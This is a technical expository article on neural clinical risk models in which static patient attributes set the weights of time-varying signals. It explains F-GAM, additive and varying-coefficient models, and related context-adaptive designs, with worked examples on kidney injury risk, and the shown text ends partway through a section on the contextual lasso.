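# Neural risk models in which static patient attributes set the weight of each time-varying signal

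## Additive risk models and why one weight per signal may not be enough

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient will suffer some harm, such as kidney injury after an operation. One family of neural risk models separates static attributes, which stay fixed over the period in question, from time-varying signals. Static attributes include age, chronic disease and type of surgery, while time-varying signals include heart rate, blood pressure and drug dose. A neural network uses the static attributes to set one weight for each signal. Each weight scales a learned curve for that signal, and the model adds the scaled curves to produce the estimate. This design is meant to let a doctor read the model term by term, while allowing the same signal value to count for more in one patient than in another.

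*A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* (Cui, Fritz and colleagues, 2019) plots how the predicted risk of acute kidney injury changes with maximum heart rate during surgery for two women from the records of a St Louis hospital. One was 57 and healthy. The other was 49 and had hypertension, chronic kidney disease and cirrhosis of the liver. The predicted risk barely changes between 80 and 90 beats per minute. Between 100 and 110 it rises for both women, but far more steeply for the one who was already ill. Two patients can illustrate the difference but not test it, though it fits what an anaesthetist would expect. Many common risk formulas cannot produce this pattern, however much data they learn from.

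### Logistic regression and the log-odds

Most clinical risk scores start from logistic regression. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, write it for a probability p and inputs x_1 to x_D as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + ... + b_D x_D

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.25. Log-odds can be any real number, so any sum of real numbers is a valid log-odds value. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a log-odds value z back into a probability.

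The same change in log-odds changes a patient's probability by an amount that depends on the starting probability. Among the 106,872 patients in whom Cui and colleagues studied kidney injury, 6.1% developed it, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.73. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises the probability from 6.1% to 9.7%, but raises a probability of 50% to 62%. A formula that treats everyone identically on the log-odds scale can therefore still change a sick patient's probability more. This does not explain the difference between the two women, because their heart-rate curves differ on the log-odds scale itself.

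A logistic regression is easy to interpret. Each coefficient b_j is the amount that one more unit of input j adds to the log-odds, and e to the power b_j is the factor by which it multiplies the odds. But the log-odds can only change in a straight line with each input. Anaesthetists worry when blood pressure is very low and also when it is very high, and a straight line can't represent both risks because it can only rise or fall. Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network for prediction*, point out that a modeller can divide blood pressure into bands and give each band its own coefficient. However, someone has to choose the bands, and do so again for every other input that a straight line doesn't fit.

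### Replacing the lines with curves

Hastie and Tibshirani's generalized additive model removes the straight lines and keeps the sum:

log-odds = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + ... + f_D(x_D)

Each f_j is a shape curve, a function of a single input estimated from the data. In the 1986 version, a smoothing procedure traced the curves one input at a time by sliding a window along the input's values and fitting a short line to the cases inside the window. Later versions built the curves from many small decision trees, which can follow sudden jumps that smooth curves flatten.

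A neural additive model learns each curve with a small neural network that takes only one input. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) trained all the networks together, then shifted each curve so that it averaged zero over the training data and put the leftover constant into a single intercept. A positive value on a shifted curve means that the input raises the patient's risk above the baseline, and a negative value means that it lowers it. The curves and the intercept fully determine the prediction, so anyone can calculate it by hand by reading the height off each plotted curve, adding the heights and the intercept, and applying the sigmoid.

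The same look-up works for a single patient. Lee and colleagues trained a neural additive model on surgical records to predict death in hospital, and listed the largest contributions for two patients who died. For the first, these were an arterial line (a catheter for continuous blood-pressure readings), at 0.993, and a severe rating on the standard scale of fitness for surgery, at 0.939. For the second, they were brain or spinal surgery, at 1.080, and an arterial line, at 0.993. Across all patients, the curve for average blood pressure in the last ten minutes of surgery was lowest near 60 mmHg and rose on both sides. Logistic regression would have missed this shape unless blood pressure had been divided into bands by hand.

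The curves describe the model exactly, but they do not by themselves justify claims about patients. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how different sets of curves can predict almost equally well when inputs carry overlapping information. In their artificial example, the outcome depends directly on three inputs. Replacing one of the three with a correlated input raised the test error only from 0.528 to 0.539, yet the two models explain the data differently. Hospital records contain many such overlaps. For instance, a total coma score and its component scores may each get a curve, and a reader then has to interpret those curves as a group.

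An additive model is easier to interpret than a black-box model, where the inputs mix freely and no input has a curve of its own. Researchers use a second method to compute post-hoc explanations for black boxes. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the black box's behaviour near one prediction. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline value among the inputs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, warns that such explanations can differ substantially from what the model actually does. In an additive model, the contributions are the same numbers that the model adds together.

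### Interactions

Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the log-odds depends on the value of the other. An additive model contains no interactions, and a subtraction is enough to prove it. Keep everything else about a patient fixed and raise the heart rate from 100 to 110. The log-odds change by

f_HR(110) − f_HR(100)

because every other term is the same before and after, and cancels. Nothing about kidneys, livers or age remains in the expression, so the healthy woman and the ill one get the same increase. More data or a larger network for the heart-rate curve would alter the size of the increase, but it would still be one size for everybody. The arterial line in Lee and colleagues' table is an instance: it adds 0.993 for both patients, although they had different operations and different risk profiles.

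The textbook remedy is a product term. *Interactions, polynomials, and splines*, a chapter of the guide to the marginaleffects statistics package, uses a formula containing b_3 X + b_4 X M, where M is a moderator, an input that strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect of X. These two terms equal (b_3 + b_4 M) X. If M is 1 for patients with kidney disease and 0 for the rest, the slope of X is b_3 without the disease and b_3 + b_4 with it. A more flexible remedy is to add a function f_jk(x_j, x_k) to the additive model for each pair of inputs. Each function is a surface that readers can inspect as a heat map, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) note in their review, *Interpretability and Explainability*.

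Clinical papers mostly use two measures of accuracy, which can show whether the extra terms improve a model. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the complication above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1, where precision is the share of flagged patients who have the complication and recall is the share of patients with the complication who are flagged.

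The AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is. A model that guesses at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome's frequency, about 0.061 for kidney injury and 0.031 for respiratory failure in Cui and colleagues' data. AUPRCs from hospitals with different complication rates are therefore not comparable, and one that looks poor may be many times better than chance. In Lee and colleagues' test set, only about 0.7% of patients died. Their best neural additive model had an AUROC of 0.921 and an average precision, a common estimate of the AUPRC, of 0.176. Logistic regression on the same inputs had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.912, but a higher average precision, 0.207. With only 87 deaths, the confidence intervals overlap so much that neither model is clearly better.

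How much pairwise terms help depends heavily on the data. In Koike's comparisons, adding them to one tree-based additive method roughly halved its error in predicting bicycle rentals, from 99.8 to 49.4. On a set of diabetes records, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.831.

The loss of readability is more predictable, because D inputs form D(D − 1)/2 pairs. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths in intensive care from 34 inputs, which form 561 pairs. A fuller version of the same data has 714 inputs, which form more than 254,000. They kept only 34 of the 561 pairs so that people could check the model in a reasonable time. The AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.850, but there were still 68 plots to review. *LIT-LVM* (2025) also notes that the pairs often outnumber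 the patients, which can lead the model to fit noise.

Doctors seem able to read individual heat maps. Hegselmann and colleagues showed twelve doctors four curves and four surfaces drawn as heat maps, and the doctors answered 83% of yes-or-no questions about them correctly. Accuracy did not differ much between the two kinds of plot, although several doctors complained that the surfaces showed only a weak signal. The sample was small, and the study tested only a selection of plots. Combining many plots is harder. Van Ness and Udell (2025), in *dnamite*, observe that once an input appears in a pair, its own curve no longer shows its whole contribution. To learn how heart rate affects the predicted risk for the woman with cirrhosis, a doctor would have to add her value on the heart-rate curve to her values on every surface that involves heart rate.

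### Coefficients that depend on the patient

The rearranged product term, (b_3 + b_4 M) X, suggests a more economical way. The slope of X need not be a straight-line function of M, and M need not be a single variable. In 1993 Hastie and Tibshirani proposed the varying-coefficient model, a regression whose coefficients are functions of other variables, the effect modifiers. *VCBART* (2020) writes it as

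Y = b_0(Z) + b_1(Z) X_1 + ... + b_p(Z) X_p + error

where Z holds the modifiers and the X's are the inputs whose effects are of interest. The application there concerns 4,167 people who took cognitive tests every two years between 2000 and 2016. The X's include socio-economic position in childhood and health in later life; the modifiers include age, race, birthplace and marital status. A poor childhood can then go with a large drop in test scores for some groups and a small one for others, and for any one person the model is still an ordinary linear regression with a short list of coefficients.

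The difficulty is estimating the coefficient functions. For a single modifier such as age, *Statistical estimation in varying coefficient models* describes a simple local regression, which estimates the coefficients at a given age from people of about that age. For a modifier with categories, *Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients* (2017) explains that each category gets its own coefficient, and the number of parameters can become very large. A surgical patient has many modifiers. Cui and colleagues had about fifty preoperative attributes, and hardly any two patients are similar on all of them, so a local method has too few similar patients to average over.

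Neural networks can learn functions of many inputs at once, and the neural designs take the varying-coefficient model as their statistical ancestor and change two things. A network computes the coefficients from the static attributes, and a learned shape curve replaces the straight line for each signal. With s for the static attributes and x_t for the t-th signal, the result is

log-odds = w_0(s) + sum over t of w_t(s) f_t(x_t)

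This is the formula of Cui and colleagues' factored generalized additive model, or F-GAM. The baseline term w_0(s) is the part of the log-odds that depends on the static attributes alone. The shape curve f_t is common to all patients. The weight w_t(s), generated from each patient's static attributes, stretches or flattens the curve, and the product w_t(s) f_t(x_t) is the signal's contribution to the log-odds. If the weights were the same for everyone, the signals would enter as they do in an ordinary additive model. The formula is much more restrictive than a full set of pairwise surfaces because signals never interact with each other, and a static attribute can only rescale a signal's curve, flipping it if the weight is negative.

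This example applies the formula to the opening case with invented numbers. Suppose the shared heart-rate curve has height 0.2 at 100 beats per minute and 0.5 at 110, and all other signals contribute zero. The healthy woman has a baseline term of −4 and a heart-rate weight of 0.4. When her heart rate rises from 100 to 110, her log-odds rise from −3.92 to −3.80 and her predicted risk from 1.9% to 2.2%. The woman with kidney disease and cirrhosis has a baseline term of −2 and a weight of 2. The same change raises her log-odds from −1.6 to −1.0, five times as much, and her predicted risk from 17% to 27%.

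## How static attributes set the weights in the factored additive model

Cui and colleagues use neural networks to learn every function in the F-GAM formula, and train the networks together. One network takes a patient's static attributes and outputs the weights and the baseline term. Each signal goes into its own small network, which outputs the height of that signal's shape curve. The model then combines these outputs according to the formula and applies the sigmoid.

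### A small network for each signal

The heart-rate network takes only heart rate as input, so a plot of its output against heart rate shows everything it has learned. F-GAM's single-input networks come from an earlier model, deep embedding logistic regression. In *Deep Embedding Logistic Regression*, Cui, Zhang and Chen describe a deep, narrow network with six layers of four units each. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned parameters, adds them up, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Just before that cut-off, batch normalisation rescales the sums, which makes a deep network easier to train. The resulting curve is made of straight segments, and training determines where it bends and how sharply. Cui, Zhang and Chen count 80 parameters per network, few enough for a model to have a separate network for each of many inputs.

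Cui and colleagues do not report the layer sizes in F-GAM itself. Each signal's network has its own parameters, but all the networks share the same depth, width, dropout rate and stopping time. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. Tuning these settings separately for close to ninety signals would have required a very large search. The shared settings also tended to prevent overfitting (fitting noise) in a handful of signals, although Cui and colleagues show no data for this.

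A network needs numerical inputs, so a lookup table maps each value of a categorical attribute, such as type of surgery, to a short list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers along with the other parameters. In the surgical data, only the static attributes needed such tables because all the signals were numbers or ordered grades.

### One network for all the weights

The weight network takes in all the static attributes at once and can combine them freely. Age might matter only together with kidney disease, or diabetes only before certain operations. The hidden layers turn the attributes into a list of intermediate numbers, h(s), and the last layer turns that list into one weight per signal. If the last layer is linear, the weight for signal t is

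w_t(s) = a_t · h(s) + c_t

where a_t is a list of parameters belonging to signal t, c_t is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Every signal uses the same h(s). Only a_t and c_t differ.

Cui and colleagues used one shared network for all the weights, rather than a separate network for each as they did for the curves, mainly to limit the number of parameters. In an example with invented sizes, a weight network with fifty numerical inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units has 2,688 parameters in its hidden layers, and each output adds 33. Ninety separate networks would need about 245,000 parameters, while one shared network needs about 5,700. The difference matters because complications are rare. Only 489 patients in the respiratory-failure data had that complication, and a random 70% of patients, the share they used for training,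 would include roughly 340 of them.

Sharing layers also lets the model use evidence from all the signals to learn which combinations of attributes matter. For example, a combination that marks fragile kidneys probably changes the importance of low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and several drugs. Separate networks would each have to learn that combination independently.

Cui and colleagues give one more reason, which concerns overlapping signals. Mean, systolic and diastolic blood pressure tend to rise and fall together. A network that outputs all three weights jointly can give one of them a high weight and the other two low weights for a given type of patient. On their account, a weight therefore reflects both how relevant a signal is for the patient and how precise its curve is in that context. A low weight on systolic pressure may only mean that the model relies on mean pressure instead.

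The shape curves cannot share hidden layers as the static attributes do. If heart rate and blood pressure entered a hidden layer together, f_HR would also depend on blood pressure and could not be plotted as a single curve. Mixing the static attributes does not cause this problem, because F-GAM has no separate curve for age or diabetes.

In F-GAM, every static attribute feeds into h(s), so a change in any of them can move every weight. *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (2025) points out that a coefficient often depends on only a few modifiers. It introduces sparseVCBART, which fits a separate set of decision trees for each coefficient and favours trees that split on a small number of modifiers. With enough data, sparseVCBART can identify which modifiers drive which coefficient.

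### The baseline term

The baseline term w_0(s) comes from a further network attached to the second-to-last layer of the weight network. It starts from the same h(s), so the model does not have to learn the same combinations of attributes twice.

Models with varying coefficients usually need a term like w_0(s). *Adding structure to generalized additive models, with applications in ecology* (2025) explains that if z changes the slope of x, the model should normally also contain an effect of z itself, or it will be misspecified. For example, if a patient with cirrhosis has signals at values where all their curves are zero, every product of weight and curve is zero, whatever the weights are. Without w_0(s), the model would predict the same risk for this patient as for a healthy patient with the same signals, and training could compensate only by distorting the weights and curves.

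Cui and colleagues interpret w_0(s) as the estimated risk before any data from the operation arrive, provided the modeller has centred the inputs appropriately. In practice, this means the curves have to be close to zero at ordinary values. Suppose the heart-rate curve equals 0.4 at an ordinary heart rate and the patient's weight on this curve is 1.5, so the heart-rate term adds 0.6 to her log-odds. If w_0(s) is −1.8, the baseline term alone corresponds to a risk of 14%, but the model's prediction at an ordinary heart rate is 23%.

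### Training the parts together

The model learns the weights and curves from labels that record only whether each patient had the complication. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(p) for a patient who had the complication and −log(1 − p) for one who did not, where p is the predicted probability of the complication. The loss is therefore largest for confident wrong predictions.

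Write y = 1 if the complication occurred and y = 0 if it did not. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − y, and the chain rule gives the derivatives for the two factors of each product:

- for the curve height f_t(x_t): (p − y) w_t(s)
- for the weight w_t(s): (p − y) f_t(x_t)

When two patients' predictions are equally wrong, a patient with a heart-rate weight of 1.5 affects the shared heart-rate curve 3.75 times as much as a patient with a weight of 0.4. The model therefore learns the curve mostly from patients whose heart-rate weight is already large. It applies the same curve to patients with weights near zero, although they hardly affect its shape.

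Cui and colleagues used two standard methods to limit overfitting, weight decay and early stopping. Weight decay penalizes large parameters inside the networks (the "weights" in its name), not the generated weights w_t(s). Early stopping ends training before the networks start to fit noise, usually when the loss on held-back patients stops improving. They kept 10% of the patients for tuning and another 20% for the final test.

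### Without static attributes, and without signals

If there are no static attributes, each weight is a constant and F-GAM becomes deep embedding logistic regression, which is an ordinary additive model. Cui, Zhang and Chen use a toy dataset to show what such a model can learn. The positive cases lie inside a circle and the negative cases outside it. No straight line separates them, but a sum of two curves, one for each input, does, because a circle is the set of points where x_1² + x_2² has a fixed value. At the point (1.2, 0.8), outside the circle, the first input contributes −0.21 and the second −8.4. The constant is zero, so the total is −8.61, and a reader can see that most of it comes from the second input.

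The additive model cannot represent another simple pattern, in which a case is positive whenever x_1 and x_2 have the same sign. Raising x_1 must increase the log-odds when x_2 is positive and reduce them when x_2 is negative, but in a sum of separate curves the effect of x_1 does not depend on x_2. If x_2 is a static attribute, F-GAM can represent the pattern with one product, using w(x_2) = x_2 and f(x_1) = x_1.

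Cui, Zhang and Chen also tested their model on public datasets, and one result suggests how much accuracy a model can lose by being additive. On 12,960 nursery-school applications with eight categorical inputs, three additive methods (logistic regression, boosted one-split trees and deep embedding logistic regression) classified 91.9%, 92.3% and 92.8% of cases correctly. A support vector machine, a decision tree and a random forest, which all allow interactions, reached 98.0%, 98.6% and 99.1%. More flexible curves added less than one percentage point here, while interactions seem to have added five or six. The gap was small or absent on several of the other datasets. On one set of census records, deep embedding logistic regression slightly beat the random forest, 84.6% to 83.8%. Cui's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Interpretable Machine Learning with Applications to Clinical Decision Support*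 (2019), presents F-GAM as the next step, with interactions added to raise accuracy further.

If there are no signals, the sum is empty and the log-odds equal w_0(s), which is an ordinary, opaque deep network. F-GAM is therefore interpretable only for the inputs that the modeller treats as signals. Cui and colleagues defend this division because a doctor can do something about blood pressure during an operation but cannot change the patient's age. That seems reasonable for an alarm in the operating room. However, anyone who wants to know why a patient's baseline is high cannot find out from the formula, because it has no terms that separate kidney disease from age or from type of surgery.

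### Two patients and two scales

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the weight and the baseline term combine and how easily their effects are confused. Suppose the curve for maximum heart rate has height 0.1 at 100 beats per minute and 0.6 at 110, and every other signal contributes zero.

| Patient | Weight | Baseline term | Log-odds at 100 | Log-odds at 110 | Risk at 100 | Risk at 110 |
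|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.4 | −3.5 | −3.46 | −3.26 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Ill | 1.5 | −1.8 | −1.65 | −0.90 | 16.1% | 28.9% |
| Ill, with the healthy patient's weight | 0.4 | −1.8 | −1.76 | −1.56 | 14.7% | 17.4% |

The ill patient's risk rises by 12.8 percentage points, roughly twenty times the healthy patient's rise of about 0.65. The difference in weights explains only part of this, because the ill patient's weight is only 3.75 times as large. In the last row, the ill patient is given the healthy patient's weight, so heart rate adds the same amount to both patients' log-odds. The ill patient's risk still rises by 2.7 points, about four times the healthy patient's rise.

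The slope of the sigmoid causes this. At probability p, the slope is p(1 − p), which is about 0.03 near a risk of 3% and about 0.13 near 16%.

Static attributes therefore modulate a signal if they change its effect on the log-odds. When heart rate rises from 100 to 110 beats per minute, the log-odds rise by 0.20 for the healthy patient and by 0.75 for the ill one, whereas without modulation, equal weights would give a rise of 0.20 for both. The same change in heart rate multiplies the healthy patient's odds by 1.22 and the ill patient's by 2.12. Cui and colleagues plot w_t(s) f_t(x_t), which is on the log-odds scale, although they label it a contribution to the predicted probability.

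An extra 2.7 percentage points of predicted risk matters equally for patient care whether it comes from the weight or from the baseline term. But it isn't evidence that the model has learned an interaction.

### What one product per signal rules out

F-GAM requires the joint effect of the static attributes and a signal to be one function of s multiplied by one function of x_t. In a table of heart-rate contributions with a row for each patient and a column for each heart rate, every row would be a multiple of the same row. A patient's weight can stretch, flatten or flip the heart-rate curve, or remove it if the weight is zero, but cannot otherwise change its shape.

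The heart-rate curve therefore bends and flattens at the same heart rates for every patient. If risk starts to climb at 100 beats per minute for one patient, it cannot start at 90 for another. In the plots for the two women in the St Louis records, both heart-rate curves are nearly flat between 80 and 90 beats per minute. Because the model uses the same curve shape for every patient, this agreement is not a separate finding about each woman.

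The weight also cancels out of certain ratios, which gives an exact test. Write g(s, x) for the true contribution of heart rate x in a patient with attributes s. If a product can represent it, then

[g(s, 110) − g(s, 100)] / [g(s, 100) − g(s, 90)]

has the same value for every patient in whom the lower part is not zero. Patients may differ in how much each step matters, but not in how the steps compare with each other.

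F-GAM cannot model interactions between signals, because each term contains only one signal. A fast heart rate together with low blood pressure might indicate blood loss more strongly than the two readings do separately, but F-GAM can only add their contributions. A modeller who knows of an important combination can calculate it beforehand and enter it as an extra signal. Cui and colleagues did this with lung compliance, which they computed as the final volume of a breath divided by the final peak pressure from the ventilator. This ratio has its own curve and weight.

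### A danger threshold that moves

Blood pressure is a more awkward case. Kidneys keep their blood flow roughly steady over a range of pressures, and below that range the flow falls as pressure falls. *Biomarker-driven risk stratification and early intervention in acute kidney injury* (Zhou, Tang and Hu, 2026) suggests that chronic hypertension may shift this range upwards, and that patients with hypertension may need a mean arterial pressure of 75 to 85 mmHg during sepsis or when blood supply to the organs is poor. A pressure of 70 mmHg could then be dangerous for a patient with hypertension but harmless for one without it.

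To see why F-GAM cannot represent this, suppose that danger begins below 60 mmHg in patients without hypertension and below 75 in patients with it. Below the threshold, each further drop of 1 mmHg adds 0.1 to the log-odds. When pressure falls from 80 to 70, the log-odds should rise by 0.5 with hypertension and stay the same without it. F-GAM computes this change as

w(s) [f(70) − f(80)]

The result must be 0.5 for patients with hypertension, so the bracket cannot be zero. The result must be zero for the other patients, which is then possible only if their weight is zero. But with a weight of zero, a pressure of 50 also adds nothing to their risk, when it should add 1.0. The baseline term cannot correct this, because it is the same at both pressures and cancels. Training can only find a compromise, such as a curve that starts to climb too early for one group and too late for the other.

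In real surgical data, the blood pressure threshold associated with kidney injury appears to move with the patient's risk before surgery. *Preoperative Risk and the Association between Hypotension and Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* (Mathis et al., 2020) studied 138,021 operations at eight hospitals and divided the patients into four groups by preoperative risk. In the lowest-risk group, low blood pressure was not associated with kidney injury. In the medium-risk group, more than ten minutes below 50 mmHg was associated with kidney injury (odds ratio 2.62, 95% confidence interval 1.65 to 4.16). In the highest-risk group, the association already appeared at 55 to 59 mmHg (odds ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.56).

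A single curve with different weights might still produce much of this pattern. These thresholds are the pressures at which an association became statistically detectable, and detection is harder where the outcome is rare. About 2% of the lowest-risk patients developed kidney injury, against 20% of the highest-risk patients, so a mild effect could go undetected in the first group. The ratio test would be more informative because it compares the log odds ratio at 55 to 59 mmHg with the log odds ratio below 50 mmHg within each group. F-GAM's product form requires the ratio between these two values to be the same in every group where blood pressure has an effect.

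Some evidence also goes against the simplest explanation, that the threshold follows each patient's usual pressure. Mathis and colleagues repeated their analysis with low pressure defined as a percentage drop from the patient's own reading before anaesthesia. The associations were weak and did not replicate in the third of the data held out for validation.

A risk model could plausibly face a blood pressure threshold that moves with hypertension, but surgical trials have not established one. Zhou and colleagues cite a trial in septic shock in which patients with chronic hypertension needed dialysis less often when doctors aimed for a higher pressure. That result may not apply to surgery. *Individualized versus conventional intraoperative blood pressure management among major non-cardiac surgery patients* (Alshammari, Ali and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine randomised trials with 4,017 patients,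 in which personal targets were based on each patient's measurements before surgery. Kidney injury or dialysis occurred in 9.5% of patients with personal targets and 10.7% of the others. The risk ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.15, which is compatible with a useful benefit and with a modest harm. One of the trials enrolled only patients with hypertension and found no difference in kidney injury, but its comparison group already had a target of 80 to 95 mmHg, so it provides little evidence about pressures near 65 mmHg.

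F-GAM can partly avoid the problem because the product restriction applies to each input separately, and several inputs can describe the same blood pressure. The whole-surgery summaries that Cui and colleagues supplied included the fractions of the operation spent below 55, 60 and 65 mmHg, each with its own weight. The model can therefore put more weight on time below 65 for one patient and on time below 55 for another. This imitates a threshold that moves between those values, though none of the cut-offs is as high as 75.

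### Several products per signal

A more general remedy is to give each signal several curves, each with its own weight. With two, the contribution of signal t becomes

w_t1(s) f_t1(x_t) + w_t2(s) f_t2(x_t)

In the hypertension example, the first curve could start to rise as pressure falls below 60 mmHg, and the second as it falls below 75. Patients without hypertension would get weights of 1 and 0, and patients with it would get 0 and 1, which reproduces both patterns exactly. A patient whose threshold lies in between is harder to fit, because weights of one half on each curve give a line that bends at both 75 and 60 instead of once at 67.5. A smoothly moving threshold therefore needs more curves. With enough products, the sum can approximate any continuous function of s and x_t over a bounded range as closely as desired. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park,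 Kong and colleagues, 2025) builds a neural network on this principle and proves that it can approximate any smooth function well.

Using three products for each of ninety signals would mean 270 curves, and 270 weights for every patient. A doctor could still view a single blood-pressure curve for the current patient, because the software can add the products before drawing it. This works for any number of products, as long as the signals do not interact. However, using several products per signal makes the model harder to check before anyone uses it. With one product per signal, reviewers can inspect ninety curves and know the shape of every future patient's curves, apart from their scale and direction. With several, a new patient may get a combination of curves that no one has inspected, and no single number measures how strongly the signal counts.

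The separate weights also become harder to interpret, because different curves and weights can give identical predictions. Suppose a patient has weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on curves f_1 and f_2. Replacing the first curve with f_1 + f_2 and changing the second weight to −0.3 leaves the contribution at 0.8 f_1 + 0.5 f_2, but the second weight is now negative.

Park and colleagues address a related ambiguity in networks that split a prediction into main effects and interactions. These networks can often make the split in more than one way, and the resulting components vary considerably with the training data and starting values. Their design permits only one split, which made the components much more stable in their experiments. A constraint of this kind could fix the total interaction between blood pressure and static attributes. It would not by itself fix the curves and weights whose products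 add up to that total, so the individual weights could still change sign without changing any prediction.

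## Other ways to generate weights from context

F-GAM is one of many models in which a network generates the coefficients of a simpler model for each case. These models differ in the network's input, the constraints on the coefficients, and what the coefficients multiply. In F-GAM, the network takes only the static attributes as input, it can output any weight, and the weights multiply learned curves. Other models differ from F-GAM in one or more of these respects, and each difference affects what a reader can learn from the weights.

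The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the general idea as a map from context to parameters. It traces the idea through varying-coefficient models in statistics, networks that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, and large pre-trained models that adapt to examples in their input.

### How freely the network may set the weights

Contextual explanation networks (CENs) put the idea in its most general form. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, split the data into a context c and attributes x. The context can be hard to describe in a few variables, like a satellite image or the text of a review. The attributes are variables that a person understands. The model has two steps, where "~" means "is drawn from":

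θ ~ P(θ | c)

y ~ P(y | x, θ)

Here θ is the parameter list of a simple model, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. A neural network turns the context into a probability distribution over such lists, and the simple model then predicts the outcome y from the attributes. Nobody observes θ, so the prediction averages over its possible values:

P(y | x, c) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | c) dθ

In the simplest version, the network puts all the probability on a single list, φ(c), and the integral disappears. For a yes-or-no outcome, this leaves

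log-odds = φ_0(c) + φ_1(c) x_1 + ... + φ_D(c) x_D

If c holds the static attributes and x holds the signals, this model is F-GAM with straight lines in place of the curves. For survival prediction, Al-Shedivat and colleagues use a more elaborate model, with a separate list of generated coefficients for each time interval. It rules out sequences in which the event has happened by one interval but not by the next.

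The function φ can be any neural network, but Al-Shedivat and colleagues see two drawbacks to this. The network may generate unstable models that fit noise. It also gives no overview, because each case has its own list of coefficients. For the patients in the St Louis kidney-injury data, that would mean more than 100,000 lists.

Their alternative is a dictionary of K linear models, θ_1 to θ_K, which all cases share. For each case, the network outputs K non-negative numbers α_1(c) to α_K(c) that add up to 1, and the coefficients are the weighted average

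θ(c) = α_1(c) θ_1 + ... + α_K(c) θ_K

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of weighting attention. The CEN learns the dictionary and the attention together. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, keeps the models in the dictionary sparse, with many coefficients equal to zero. With K = 1, every case gets the same linear model. As K grows, the CEN approaches the flexibility of a deep network.

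A reviewer can inspect the dictionary as a whole because it limits the coefficients any case can receive. Suppose it has three models, whose coefficients for some attribute are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A weighted average of these numbers always lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so every future case will get a coefficient in that range, and none will be negative. F-GAM doesn't limit its weights this way, so an unusual patient may get one far outside the range seen in testing.

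Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested the dictionary on classifying clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. The context was a set of satellite images, and the attributes were 65 categorical variables from a living-standards survey. The dictionary held 16 models, but the network mostly chose between two, labeled M1 and M2 in the paper. It tended to choose M1 for urban areas and M2 for rural ones. The two models give very different weights to attributes such as the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick. A reader can therefore see how the model treats most of the country by comparing only two lists of weights.

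Al-Shedivat and colleagues also show that M1 is more common where night lights are bright. This only weakly supports the urban interpretation, because the image network had already been trained to predict night-light intensity. The survey's urban and rural labels are better evidence, since the network selected between the models using the images alone. Still, the dataset was small, with 500 clusters for training and 142 for testing, and the clean split into two models may not be typical. The network used its dictionary differently in a second task, on film reviews, where two of the 16 models gave opposite weights to words about children and family and to words about sex and violence. This suggests that the network scored family films by a different standard.

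An older design, the mixture of experts, also has K models and a network that divides the weight among them, but it averages their predictions instead of their coefficients. It is the special case of a CEN in which P(θ | c) puts probability α_k(c) on each dictionary model θ_k. Suppose two equally weighted logistic models give a patient log-odds of −3 and 1. Averaging the coefficients gives log-odds of −1, a risk of 27%, while averaging the predictions, 4.7% and 73.1%, gives a risk of 39%. Only the first method gives a single list of coefficients that a doctor could read. In Uganda the two methods would have differed little, because the network usually put nearly all the weight on one model.

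Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas (2026), in *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression*, assume that there are only a few contexts, each with its own linear model. Their motivating example is the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin and uses a regression formula to convert the absorbed light into a blood-oxygen level. A standard device uses one formula for everyone, and growing evidence suggests that it is less accurate on darker skin. A device might instead estimate skin shade from the same light signal and choose a formula to match.

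Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas use one part of their network to compare the context variable with a series of cut points and another to compute the regression. With three contexts, the regression part starts from the first model, f_1, adds f_2 − f_1 past the first cut point, and adds f_3 − f_2 past the second. The other models cancel, leaving only the one for the current context. A large negative number keeps each difference switched off until the context variable passes the corresponding cut point. They prove that a network of this form can exactly reproduce any such set of linear models, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded range.

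The proof covers contexts ordered along a single scale. This suits skin shade, but combinations of kidney disease, age and type of surgery have no natural order. Sharp cut points would also give two nearly identical patients different formulas if they fell on opposite sides of a cut. In their experiments, Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas replaced the sharp switches with smooth ones, which blends the models near a cut. They tested the network only on simulated data, with three contexts and one input besides the context variable, so its value for real oximeters is unknown.

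A dictionary of sparse models does not guarantee sparse results, as Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, point out. If one dictionary model uses only heart rate and another uses only blood pressure, a blend of them uses both. The contextual lasso instead restricts the final coefficients. A network first computes an unrestricted coefficient η_j for each feature from the context. A last layer then moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount τ, and stops at zero:

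β_j = sign(η_j) max(|η_j| − τ, 0)

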